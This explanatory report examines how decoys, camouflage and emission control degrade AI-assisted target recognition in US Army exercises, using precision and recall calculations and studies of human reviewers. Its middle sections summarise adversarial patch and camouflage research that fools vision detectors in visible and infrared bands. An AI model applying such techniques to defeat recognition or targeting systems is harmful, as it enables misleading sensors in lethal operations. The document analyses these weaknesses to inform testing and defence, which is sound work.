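# How opposing forces use deception against AI-enabled sensing and targeting in large military exercises

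## The exercises, the opposing forces and the AI being tested

Armies use large field exercises to train units and test new equipment. In recent years that equipment has included artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out vehicles in drone and satellite images and helps pass them as targets to artillery and aircraft. The US Army tests such software in two series of events, Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon. It also trains its brigades at permanent combat training centers, where a resident unit called the opposing force (OPFOR) plays the enemy. The OPFOR hides, moves around and lays false trails, as a real enemy would.

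People used decoys and camouflage long before AI, and mostly designed them to fool human observers. A recognition program and a person can each fail where the other would not. How much this difference matters depends on which tasks the software does and which it leaves to people.

### From a parked tank to a strike

If a drone flies over an enemy tank, the targeting chain starts when the drone records the tank and ends when someone checks the wreck. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how one Army corps built its targeting software, lists the steps in order. Soldiers find possible targets, identify them, locate them, rule out those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then examine the damage.

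Much of the US military now works through these steps on one platform, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir. It shows pictures, radar data and intercepted signals on one map and handles each target from first detection to the order to fire. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave officials until the end of September to make it a program of record, which would give it its own place in the Pentagon's budget, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

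The name "Maven" is used for both a Pentagon program and a platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two. Maven is the wider program, begun in 2017, which includes the models that recognize objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays what those models find. A decoy that fools a recognition model defeats one part of Maven, and the platform will pass on the mistake just as it would a correct report.

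A computer-vision model, trained on labeled pictures to recognize vehicles, first searches the drone's video of the tank by the trees and puts a yellow box around a likely target. An analyst accepts or rejects the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop reported that he turned an object on the screen into a detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a queue for action. Users also choose which recognition algorithms to run. Probasco heard from soldiers who had switched an algorithm off when they noticed its accuracy falling.

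Software also does much of the work of merging reports from different sensors. A radar may have picked up the tank an hour earlier, and a listening post may have taken a bearing on its radio. The platform shows these reports on the same map, where an operator can see whether they agree. Reports that agree are more believable, so a careful deceiver will try to create false evidence for more than one sensor.

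People decide whether to strike. The request goes up the chain of command, where officers judge whether the tank is a lawful target and worth the ammunition. The software ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user picks one and orders the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said of combat operations over Iran in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. After the strike, analysts use new drone or satellite imagery to judge whether the tank is out of action.

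Human approval protects against deception less than it may seem to, because the analyst usually sees the same picture as the model, with a box and a label already on it, and the officer higher up relies on the analyst. An inflatable tank can therefore fool both the model and the person checking it. A news report may also say a decoy fooled "the AI" when only a person's judgment was involved. Speed doesn't protect against deception either, because the sensor-to-shooter time (from a sensor's detection to a weapon receiving or acting on the data) can be just as short for a fake tank as for a real one.

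### Who runs the exercises and who plays the enemy

Project Convergence is meant to help the Army decide what to buy and how to fight with it. The Army Futures and Concepts Command runs it, and a board of three-star officers chooses the technologies, according to Borgeson's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). Its sixth main event, Capstone 6, took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. Borgeson's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (2026) reports that about 10,000 people took part and tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The 4th Infantry Division was the main unit under test, and the Army most wanted to learn about the division's new command network. Fort Irwin's resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, played the enemy, supplemented by computer-generated units. Borgeson writes for the command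 that runs the event, so these are the organizers' descriptions. Some AI at such events does work other than target recognition. COA-GPT, a tool at Capstone 6, drafts courses of action for commanders, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A decoy would affect it only through what other systems had reported.

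Scarlet Dragon belongs to XVIII Airborne Corps, the headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, whose units deploy at short notice. It began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The corps used the series to develop the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, with company engineers sitting beside the soldiers. Probasco describes a progression from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the Department of War's account of the December 2025 event, nobody plays the enemy. Radar crews tracked the 82nd Airborne Division's own Apache helicopters, and rocket crews practiced getting on and off transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven. One of the corps' imagery specialists liked the event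 because it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom helps people develop new tools, but it does not produce a fixed test that someone could repeat with decoys added.

*How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) describes a training center rotation, in which a brigade travels to the center and fights the resident opposing force through a 14-day simulated campaign. The brigade's commanders use the results to judge whether it is ready for war. The Army has four such centers: Fort Irwin, Fort Polk in Louisiana, Hohenfels in Germany, and a newer one with its headquarters in Hawaii and a large training area in Alaska. The U.S. Army's regulation for these sites, *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), requires each to provide a "freethinking" opposing force "with an equal chance to win". It also lets organizers adjust the opposing force's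 capabilities to suit the training objectives, so the chance is equal only within the limits they set. Each center's operations group runs the fight, and its observers travel with the units, judge engagements and lead the discussions afterwards. Their job is to assess the brigade, so any targeting software it brings gets a hard test but is not necessarily evaluated.

### Live fire, mixed experiments and force-on-force

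The name of an event does not settle what kind of test it was, because one event can combine several formats.

In a live-fire demonstration, crews shoot real ammunition at targets that the organizers have prepared. At Fort Irwin, the live-fire trainers position the targets within a scenario that the unit can carry out safely. Targets such as plywood tanks do not move away when a drone appears, and nobody on the range gains if the shooters miss. A hit is good evidence that the data reached the gun and that the gun was accurate, but it is evidence about deception only if someone put decoys among the targets or hid some of them.

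Few armies can afford to put several divisions in the desert at once, so some experiments connect soldiers in the field to units that exist only in computers. Lt. Col. Charles Timm, who led the simulations at Capstone 6, says in Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) that their primary output is messages that stand for units and load the network with a realistic amount of traffic. This is a sensible way to test whether a network will hold up, but it doesn't test a recognition model, because a simulated tank battalion never appears on camera and its messages already identify it. Timm also hoped to add a fuller model of "non-kinetic" effects, which include jamming and cyberattack, by the next experiment.

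In a force-on-force exercise, two sides maneuver freely against each other with simulated fire. The opposing force benefits when the other side's sensors fail, and it can choose tricks that the testers did not think of. Capstone 6 moved in this direction. Col. Shaun Conlin, who helped coordinate it, told Borgeson that earlier experiments had been "strictly controlled" and that this one allowed much more free play. Some of the sensing may still be artificial. Under the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), the rulebook for Fort Irwin, the staff simulate some surveillance systems and may hold back or modify reports of intercepted signals to suit the scenario. If a visiting brigade misses a false radio signal there, the cause could be its equipment, its analysts or the exercise script.

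### How a simulated shot becomes a kill

Exercises use simulated fire, so armies need a way to decide what each shot did, which they call adjudication. At Fort Irwin, soldiers and vehicles carry laser transmitters and detectors. When a tank fires a simulated shot, its laser sends a code identifying the weapon, and the target's equipment registers a near miss, a hit that stops the vehicle moving, a hit that stops it shooting, or the vehicle's destruction. For artillery, a computer system assesses the damage around the point of impact, and staff mark the spot with pyrotechnics. The laser result normally stands, but observers overrule it when something has covered the detectors or when the equipment plainly fails to reproduce battlefield conditions.

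A camouflage net that hides a vehicle can also block the laser, so the National Training Center forbids nets over the detectors. It makes an exception for reconnaissance troops, who may stay hidden under their nets and keep reporting. If someone engages them, an observer decides the outcome manually. Observers can also give leaders a second life, and the head of the operations group can bring whole units back into the fight to meet a training objective. The final kill count therefore partly reflects decisions made for training purposes.

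An inflatable decoy tank without detectors cannot register a hit, so a barrage that lands on it may be recorded as a mission with no result, much like a barrage that missed a real tank. To tell the two apart, the organizers need truth data, an independent record of where every real target and decoy stood.

The opposing force's vehicles can cause an AI model to make recognition errors even when no deception is intended. Armies rarely have enough foreign tanks for training, so they use surrogates, which are vehicles altered to look like an enemy type. For instance, an American M113 personnel carrier with a mock turret can stand in for a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle. The likeness may be good enough for a soldier at a distance, but a model trained on photographs of the real vehicle may not recognize the copy. A model trained on copies may pick up features that no real enemy vehicle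 has.

### Decoys, camouflage and emission control

Each deception method works on particular sensors. A camera records visible light. A thermal imager records heat, so a warm engine stands out at night. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, and some radars report only moving objects. A radio direction finder detects transmissions and locates their source without transmitting anything.

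A decoy is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target. An inflatable tank, in its simplest form, can fool only a camera. To convince a thermal imager it needs a heater, and to convince a radar it needs material that reflects radio waves as steel does. Even then, it will not appear on a radar that reports only moving objects unless something tows it. A decoy can also be just a signal. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan for phones that would mimic real people to fool enemy AI. These phones would deceive systems that intercept signals but would have no effect on an overhead camera.

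Camouflage makes a real target harder to see or to tell from its surroundings. A patterned net over a parked tank breaks up its outline for the camera. An ordinary net does much less against a thermal imager while the engine is hot, and radar may detect the tank through it, so armies also buy nets with materials that hold back heat or scatter radio waves. Camouflage leads a system to miss real targets, while decoys lead it to report false ones, and a system can be good at avoiding one error and poor at avoiding the other.

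Emission control means limiting or shaping one's own radio and radar transmissions so that the enemy cannot detect them or interpret them correctly. For example, a command post might switch off its radios and send messages by motorcycle. This affects direction finders and other signal receivers, but the tents and trucks remain just as visible to a camera, and the command post loses some of its ability to command.

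The National Training Center at Fort Irwin also lets visiting units use decoys, camouflage, feints and false sounds if they submit their plans to the exercise staff for coordination. A report that "decoys worked" there may therefore describe a visiting brigade fooling an opposing force that used no AI.

Success in these events has meant a shell hitting a prepared target, a message crossing a crowded network, or a brigade beating the regiment stationed at Fort Irwin. To judge from any of these whether the AI would work against an enemy trying to fool it, one has to know who was deceiving whom, whether a program or a person recognized the targets, and what the organizers measured.

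## What calculation predicts when a targeting chain meets decoys and concealment

Two ratios describe how well a system finds targets. Recall is the share of the real targets present that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real:

recall = real targets reported ÷ real targets present

precision = real targets reported ÷ all targets reported

Camouflage mainly lowers recall, and decoys mainly lower precision.

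Neither recall nor precision includes time, so a fast chain can still do badly on both. A missed tank does not affect the average sensor-to-shooter time because it is never timed. Organizers can calculate that average from the software's log, but they need truth data to calculate recall and precision.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. They show how the quantities interact and are not measurements of Maven or any other system.

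An opposing force has 40 real vehicles in an area. The recognition system has a recall of 0.8, so it reports 32 of them and misses eight. It also raises four false alarms over things like rocks and farm machinery. Of its 36 reports, 32 are correct, so its precision is 89%.

The opposing force then camouflages its vehicles, and recall falls to 0.3. It also sets out 80 decoys, and the system mistakes 60% of them for vehicles. Of the system's 64 reports, 12 (19%) are now real vehicles, 48 are decoys and four are the same false alarms as before.

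| Assumed case | Real vehicles reported | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 32 | 4 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Camouflage only | 12 | 4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Decoys only | 32 | 52 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Camouflage and decoys | 12 | 52 | 0.3 | 19% |

With camouflage alone, three in four reports are still correct, so a commander who checked only the reports would see little sign that 28 vehicles were still hidden. With decoys alone, the system still finds 32 vehicles, but someone has to pick them out from 52 false reports.

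The chain is as fast as before in every row. But if a crew handles the reports one at a time, at three minutes each, it spends 192 minutes on the 64 reports in the last row and reaches 12 real vehicles. That is 16 minutes per real vehicle, compared with about three and a half minutes without deception.

The result depends heavily on how many decoys the opposing force can afford. With 20 instead of 80, precision would be 43%.

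Research on camouflage supports the assumption that recall falls, but not the assumed size of the fall. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicles, then tested it on seven of those types. Its score fell from 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It scored lowest on vehicles covered with branches and foliage (54.1), followed by those under nets (60.4). The score is mean average precision, which combines precision at many levels of recall with how accurately the detector places its boxes, so it can't be used as a measure of recall. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another, whereas a drone camera far overhead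 may miss the vehicle entirely.

Stein and colleagues recovered some of that loss by using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures, which raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9. Even pasting black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6. A method of camouflage may therefore lose part of its effect once the system's developers expect it.

How often a targeting system accepts decoys depends on the resolution of its imagery. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article by two US air defense officers, describes Ukrainian decoys of the Patriot air defense system built from painted wood, metal and broken parts. Russian drone crews and analysts, who are people rather than algorithms, mistake them for real equipment because they work from low-resolution video. Russia uses cheap drones because Ukrainian air defenses threaten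 the better ones. Euromaidan Press, relaying a report in *The Times*, reports that Russian drones and satellites can tell traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment. Both accounts can be true, because a wooden launcher that passes for real in grainy video may not in a sharp satellite image.

### A second sensor and the condition of independence

The force can defend against decoys by checking each report with another sensor. Suppose a thermal imager confirms 90% of the real vehicles and rejects 75% of the decoys and false alarms. On average, the check removes 39 false reports and about one real vehicle, leaving 13 false reports and 10.8 real vehicles. Precision rises from 19% to 45% (10.8 of 23.8).

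The imager passes 90% of real vehicles and 25% of false ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a report is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6. If a sensor passes decoys as often as real vehicles, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors make errors independently, so a decoy that gets past the camera is no more likely than any other to get past the imager. The opposing force can easily break that assumption. If it has only 20 heaters and puts them in the 20 decoys that look most realistic, the imager still rejects 60 of the 80 decoys, the same 75% as before, but 20 decoys get past both sensors instead of 12, and precision drops to 34%. If every decoy has a heater good enough to get it past the imager as often as a real vehicle, precision is 20%, almost the same as with the camera alone.

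Intelligence officers knew the principle long before computer vision. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists ten maxims from a 1981 CIA research project, including one named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who advised Churchill's wartime government. According to Jones's maxim, each additional channel of information makes the victim harder to deceive, but the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception.

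Decoy makers already try to imitate several signatures. Forces News describes inflatable vehicles with a built-in heat source that crews can set up in minutes. Kyiv Post reports on decoys with metallic fibers that imitate thermal and radar signatures, mounted on small radio-controlled tracked platforms so they can move. According to UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, engineers are exploring components that would emit false radio or radar signals. These reports describe what the decoys are designed to do, but none gives the share that fooled a given sensor.

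Experiments show that a single object can mislead recognition software in the visible and infrared bands at once. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) notes that a pattern that changes only a vehicle's visible texture fails against infrared. But *CDUPatch* (2025) found that boards printed in different colors also had different infrared textures, and used this to design one patch that misled detectors in both bands. *MEC-Patch* (2026) achieved a similar result by choosing materials according to how readily they give off heat. These patches interfere with the recognition of real objects rather than imitating vehicles, but they undermine the same assumption of independence.

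Sensor errors can also be correlated without enemy action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a technical text on how robots sense and act, warns that software becomes overconfident when it combines related measurements as though they were independent. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (2022) gives a formula for the size of the effect. If *n* sensors have errors with correlation *c*, they count as only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent sensors. Six sensors with a correlation of one quarter count as about 2.7, and adding more never raises the total above four. The formula applies to measurements such as a target's position, not to yes-or-no recognition, but it shows why a map with many agreeing reports can look more convincing than it should.

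### Emission control and the missing cue

A drone's camera covers a small part of the battlefield at a time, so its crew often relies on radio signals to know where to look. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025) explains how the opposing force at Fort Irwin hunts a visiting brigade's command posts. Receivers first locate a post by its satellite and radio transmissions. A drone then flies to that location and stays only long enough to confirm the target, and artillery fires. Here the visiting brigade is the side that needs to deceive, and Dolan, an intelligence trainer there, describes analysts rather than AI identifying the target.

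In an example that again uses assumed numbers, a cue more than triples a drone's chance of finding a vehicle. A drone that searches one square kilometer a minute for two hours covers 30% of a 400-square-kilometer area. If its recognition system identifies 80% of the vehicles it sees, the chance of finding a particular vehicle is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. A radio fix that narrows the search to four square kilometers lets the drone cover all of it in four minutes, and the chance rises to 80%. By keeping its radios silent, the vehicle's crew cuts the risk by more than two-thirds without changing how the vehicle looks. A test that scored the recognition system only on images that contained a vehicle would not measure this effect.

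Russian practice in Ukraine shows how much a force can depend on such cues. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews, searches for signals from their high-power antennas. The paper calls these signals "probably essential" to finding camouflaged crews.

Radio silence works better when a decoy is transmitting. Dolan recommends a false command post with working radios, tents, vehicles and broken antennas. The real post sends its messages at low power to a relay at the false one, which rebroadcasts them, so the real traffic appears to come from the wrong place. Soldiers can pipe a vehicle's exhaust through a mock generator to heat it. A drone crew following the radio signal then finds the tents, antennas and warm generator it expected. The radio fix and the video seem to confirm the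 target independently, although the same team staged both. Dolan describes the method but gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

Emission control also makes silent decoys more believable, according to the Modern War Institute article. If real Patriot radars transmitted regularly, an analyst could dismiss a radar that never did, but Ukrainian crews keep their real radars quiet much of the time.

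### Whether a person catches the error

In the calculation, a person who confirms targets is one more sensor, useful to the extent that they reject false targets the algorithm has accepted.

People and software make somewhat different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. People's results correlated less with each model's, at 0.26 to 0.34. For images like these, a person would be a better check on an algorithm than a second algorithm.

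In other fields, the cases that are hard for people and those that are hard for AI may overlap more. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. An opposing force can seek out such overlap. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns meant to hide people from both a drone's software and a human observer. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents similar camouflage for vehicles, though only in edited photographs.

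The analyst in a targeting chain also usually sees the algorithm's answer before forming their own. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested how this affects judgment. Seventeen people watched a drone's view in virtual reality and had two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A red or blue marker on the object showed the AI's verdict, and the researchers had told participants that the AI could be wrong. In low light, when the marker was wrong, participants were right only 43.5% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

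Adding reviewers didn't help when the marker was wrong. In simulated teams built from the individual answers, a majority vote of eight people was right 42.6% of the time with a wrong marker and 99% of the time with a correct one. Voting normally cancels out individual mistakes, but here everyone had seen the same misleading marker.

In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. But in 44.4% of trials they failed to take correct advice. A reviewer this skeptical would reject real targets as well as decoys.

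The difference in procedure probably explains much of the gap. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, and the 3.9% covers only rounds in which they could check the aircraft's features by eye. In the harder rounds the researchers hid one feature completely, so the cadets could not verify the advice. Confirming a camouflaged vehicle in poor video, with a box already around it, is closer to those harder rounds and to the drone experiment.

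Neither experiment included a decoy. In both, the AI gave false advice about real objects, and the best individuals in the drone study still averaged 82.6% when the marker was wrong. A good decoy puts the false evidence in the image itself, so an analyst who ignores the algorithm may still make the same mistake. Showing the analyst a view from another angle or sensor should therefore help more than asking a colleague to look at the same frame.

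### What a false engagement costs

The first effect of deception is higher ammunition use. If the force in the worked example fires at every report, it needs 5.3 fire missions for each real vehicle it engages, compared with 1.1 when nobody is deceiving it. An independent second sensor reduces the 5.3 to 2.2.

A force that strikes a decoy also loses time, even if it later discovers the trick. According to the Modern War Institute article, by the time Russian analysts recognize a Patriot decoy in the strike footage, the real unit has had a chance to fire or move. If they never recognize it, they also record a kill that didn't happen. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries as of October and was still using them. The article attributes the inflated claims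 to decoys, but officials also exaggerate for propaganda, so the claims are weak evidence of how many decoys worked.

Firing can also reveal a gun's position. Dolan advises commanders to have radar ready to trace the shells back when the enemy fires at a false command post, and to strike the guns that have exposed themselves "for a valueless engagement". They can also wait for the drone that comes to inspect the post and shoot it down. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe Russian drones watching for muzzle flashes, and cite a pro-Russian website's count of about 1,300 strikes by Lancet attack drones on Ukrainian artillery in 2024. The count does not show how many of those guns had revealed their positions by firing, let alone by firing at decoys.

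A force may still be right to shoot at targets that are probably fake. Ukrainian air defense crews faced this choice in 2024, when most of the drones in a Russian attack were decoys and radar could not distinguish them from armed ones. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reports that the crews tried to jam or shoot down all of them because letting an armed one through was too dangerous. Firing makes sense when the value of hitting a real target, multiplied by the chance that the target is real, exceeds the cost of the shot. At 19% precision, a real target has to be worth more than five times the cost of firing, including the risk to the gun.

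## Live-fire demonstrations against prepared targets

The Army's live-fire demonstrations have mostly measured how quickly target data reaches a weapon, rather than how often the system's reports are right. A commander needs the second figure when deciding whether to fire at a doubtful target. Two series of these demonstrations began in 2020, when the Army held the first Project Convergence at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and XVIII Airborne Corps started Scarlet Dragon at Fort Bragg.

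### From satellite to gun at Yuma

More than 500 people took part in Project Convergence 2020, which lasted six weeks and ended that September with a demonstration for journalists. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes the demonstration across three phases of an imagined invasion.

In the first phase, low-orbit satellites detected anti-aircraft missile launchers. A ground station in Washington state processed the data, and its operator sent a target message to Yuma, where the Army turned it into a fire command for a prototype long-range cannon. A scout helicopter then used the object-detection program Dead Center to locate the air defenses' command post, a wheeled armored personnel carrier. Small drones launched from the helicopter relayed data over more than 50 km. A Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, flew in at 300 feet and hit the vehicle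 with a missile.

The second phase added FIRESTORM, a program that recommends which weapon should fire at a target. It combined the incoming reports into a map and picked the weapon in the best position. The cannon hit a rocket launcher about 56 km away. In the third phase, ground vehicles and a small drone used target-recognition software to search for armored vehicles, and FIRESTORM assigned mortars and other weapons to what they found.

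*Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, describes two points of human control. A person approved each target that the AI had identified and located, and a person confirmed the release of the weapon that the software had chosen. FIRESTORM, the software that recommended weapons, began only after a target had been identified. If the first person had accepted a decoy, FIRESTORM would have recommended a weapon suited to destroying it.

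Aviation Week lists missile launchers, a rocket launcher and several kinds of armored vehicle among the targets. *AI-Accelerated Attack* (Osborn, 2020) names the SA-22 air defense system and the T-72 tank, both of Russian or Soviet design. Aviation Week does not specify whether the targets were real vehicles, surrogates or mock-ups, and does not mention any attempt to hide them or place decoys among them.

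### What the 20 seconds covered

The best-known result from Yuma is a drop from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in what C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* calls the sensor-to-shooter timeline and Aviation Week calls the decision cycle. Neither source gives the exact start and end points or specifies whether 20 seconds was an average or the best attempt.

Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who directed the event, told reporters that the aim was to shorten the time between sensing a target and passing it to the weapon, which suggests that the Army stopped the clock before anyone fired. For the cannon, the clock must have stopped before impact, because a shell would have to average 2.8 km a second to cover 56 km in 20 seconds, far faster than any howitzer can fire. The figure also leaves out the time needed to check whether the shot hit the right target.

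It is unclear whether the 20 seconds included both human approvals. If they did, the approvers had very little time to compare the picture with one from another sensor, which is the main defense against a decoy. According to C4ISRNET, FIRESTORM's recommendations appeared on screen almost instantly so that operators could review and approve them quickly.

The Army also needed a lot of preparation to reach that speed. Coffman said that linking satellites to guns and aircraft took "weeks of hard coding". Engineers from Carnegie Mellon University worked beside the soldiers, and software engineers rewrote and updated algorithms on the range. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but the result is a poor guide to a first encounter with an enemy, because engineers could not correct the algorithms in advance for a decoy they had never seen.

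### Brittle recognition and two misses

To prepare the recognition software, the Army collected more than 3.5 million images of friendly and opposing tanks and other vehicles. Gen. Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, told reporters that every additional image makes an algorithm better. But a large collection isn't necessarily varied, because a few minutes of drone video can supply thousands of nearly identical images of one parked tank. Camouflage experiments by Stein and colleagues suggest that the content of the images matters too, since their detector improved on camouflaged vehicles once its training images included artificial camouflage.

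Even with all these images, the recognition was unreliable. "Aided target recognition, it's brittle," Coffman told Aviation Week, meaning that it worked in some conditions and failed when they changed. He wanted more training data and better performance from moving vehicles on rough ground. AFCEA uses "brittle" more narrowly, for the recognition of air defense targets. Neither source gives an error rate. Coffman's explanation involved motion and terrain, so the software was unreliable even without enemy deception.

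C4ISRNET reported how the weapons missed two targets on the day reporters watched. In one case, a Gray Eagle found the target and sent a second drone the order to drop a glide bomb, which the Gray Eagle was supposed to guide. The network connection failed and the bomb missed. In the other, the long-range cannon fired an XM1113 shell that landed beside its target and did not explode. This was the first time the Army had fired an XM1113 with high explosive inside, according to Brig. Gen. John Rafferty, who oversaw the artillery program.

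The system had found the right object both times, so neither miss was a recognition error. A count of destroyed targets would still record both as failures, and it would record a success if a shell had destroyed an inflatable tank that the software had taken for a real one.

The network caused more trouble than those two shots suggest. The Army had designed it for a single brigade, and Coffman concluded it would be insufficient at a larger scale. Connecting ground and air was especially difficult, and crosswinds grounded the relay drones on many days. Still, participants obtained satellite data more than 350 times in six weeks, and some systems automatically exchanged data that officials had expected soldiers to retype. These results concern moving information, which the event was well suited to test.

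The Army planned to add the other US services in 2021 and allied forces in 2022. By Capstone 6 in 2026, the series also had a live opposing force.

### The inflatable tank

Scarlet Dragon started with fewer resources. Its early runs used whatever units and equipment were available, and Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, called them "a pickup game", according to MeriTalk (2024), a technology news site.

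At a conference in August 2024, Cogbill described the first run. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which struck the tank. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Cogbill said it took less than one by 2024.

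Bloomberg has described the 2020 target as a decommissioned tank, which would make it a real vehicle. The two versions may refer to separate tests. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2021* (2021) dates the start of the series to September 2020, whereas MeriTalk places the first exercise in December. This difference does not establish that there were two tests. Cogbill had started in his post only two months before the talk, so he was probably relaying the corps' own history.

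If Cogbill's version is right, the corps counted it as a success when its system identified a dummy as a tank. The organizers had good reason to count it, since they had put the dummy there for the system to find. In war, the same detection would be a false report and would waste a missile. If there had been one real tank hidden nearby and the system had missed it, recall and precision would both have been zero, but passing on the target would have taken exactly as long.

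The run suggests that an inflatable dummy could pass for a tank with the imagery and algorithm that the corps had in 2020. It doesn't show whether the algorithm would have confused the dummy with a real tank beside it, because Cogbill described only one target, in plain view. It also isn't clear how much of the recognition the software did alone, because soldiers and Marines worked with it. If developers treat such detections as correct examples in training, they will teach the next version to report inflatables as tanks.

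### Comparing the times

The reported times from the two series are hard to put on one scale.

| Event | Reported time | What officials said it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence 2020, before and after | 20 minutes, then 20 seconds | Sensor to shooter, or the decision cycle |
| Scarlet Dragon, first run, 2020 | 743 minutes | A "digital target pass" |
| Scarlet Dragon, October 2021 | Nearly 50% less than in the first event | Moving data from sensor to shooter |
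| Scarlet Dragon, by August 2024 | Under one minute | A "digital target pass" |

Within a few months in 2020, the Army reported times of 20 seconds at one event and 743 minutes, more than 2,000 times as long, at the other. Part of the difference must come from the equipment, since Yuma had a purpose-built network and weeks of programming, but the timing may also have started or stopped at different points. Someone trying to show the benefit of AI would get very different results depending on which figure they chose as the baseline.

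In 2021, Col. Melissa Solsbury, the corps' chief data officer, said the time had fallen by nearly half since the first Scarlet Dragon event, but officials would not disclose the time itself, according to Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*. If she was measuring the same interval as Cogbill, a pass still took more than six hours after the first year, and most of the improvement came between late 2021 and 2024. The corps changed its software, connections and procedures together during those years, so the fall to under a minute cannot be credited to recognition algorithms alone.

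Speed has some value against deception. An enemy crew can leave a hiding place within 12 hours and set up an inflatable where it had been, so that a missile fired on old data hits the dummy. Passing target data in one minute leaves too little time for this swap, but it does not help against a decoy that was already in place when the satellite passed.

### Finding targets in a larger area

In March 2021 the corps planned a second live-fire run with Marine F-35s, Air Force A-10s, Army rocket launchers and commercial satellites. Col. Joe O'Callaghan, its fire support coordinator, said in Breaking Defense's *Army AI Gets Live Fire Test Next Week* (2021) that the AI was "ready to fight tonight". He said analysts had traditionally studied only reports of possible sightings, but the AI could also use pictures in which nothing appeared and help people ask what the absence meant. This use depends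 heavily on how well the enemy hides.

A picture with no detections is useful evidence that an area is empty only if the system would probably have detected a vehicle there. Suppose there is an even chance that a patch of woodland contains a vehicle, and ignore false alarms. If recall is 0.8, a picture with no detections lowers that chance to about 17%. If camouflage has cut recall to 0.3, the chance is still about 41%. Software that still assumed a recall of 0.8 would wrongly mark the woodland as probably empty, even though it had made no false detections.

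The October 2021 run covered a much larger area. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) previewed a search of about 7,200 square kilometers across several ranges from Virginia to Georgia, with thousands of potential targets. The corps adapted Project Maven's drone-video software to analyze satellite images. An F-35 was to drop two GBU-32 guided bombs on range targets the AI had selected.

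The aircraft dropped no weapons on the targets because the weather made it unsafe, Army Times reported after the run. The organizers still worked through the steps leading up to a strike, and used the bad weather to try algorithms on synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radio echoes and can see through cloud. Wasserbly (2021), in *AUSA 2021*, confirms that the series was using both this kind of satellite radar and ordinary satellite imagery. Checking one against the other could expose a purely visual decoy, but officials reported no test of that.

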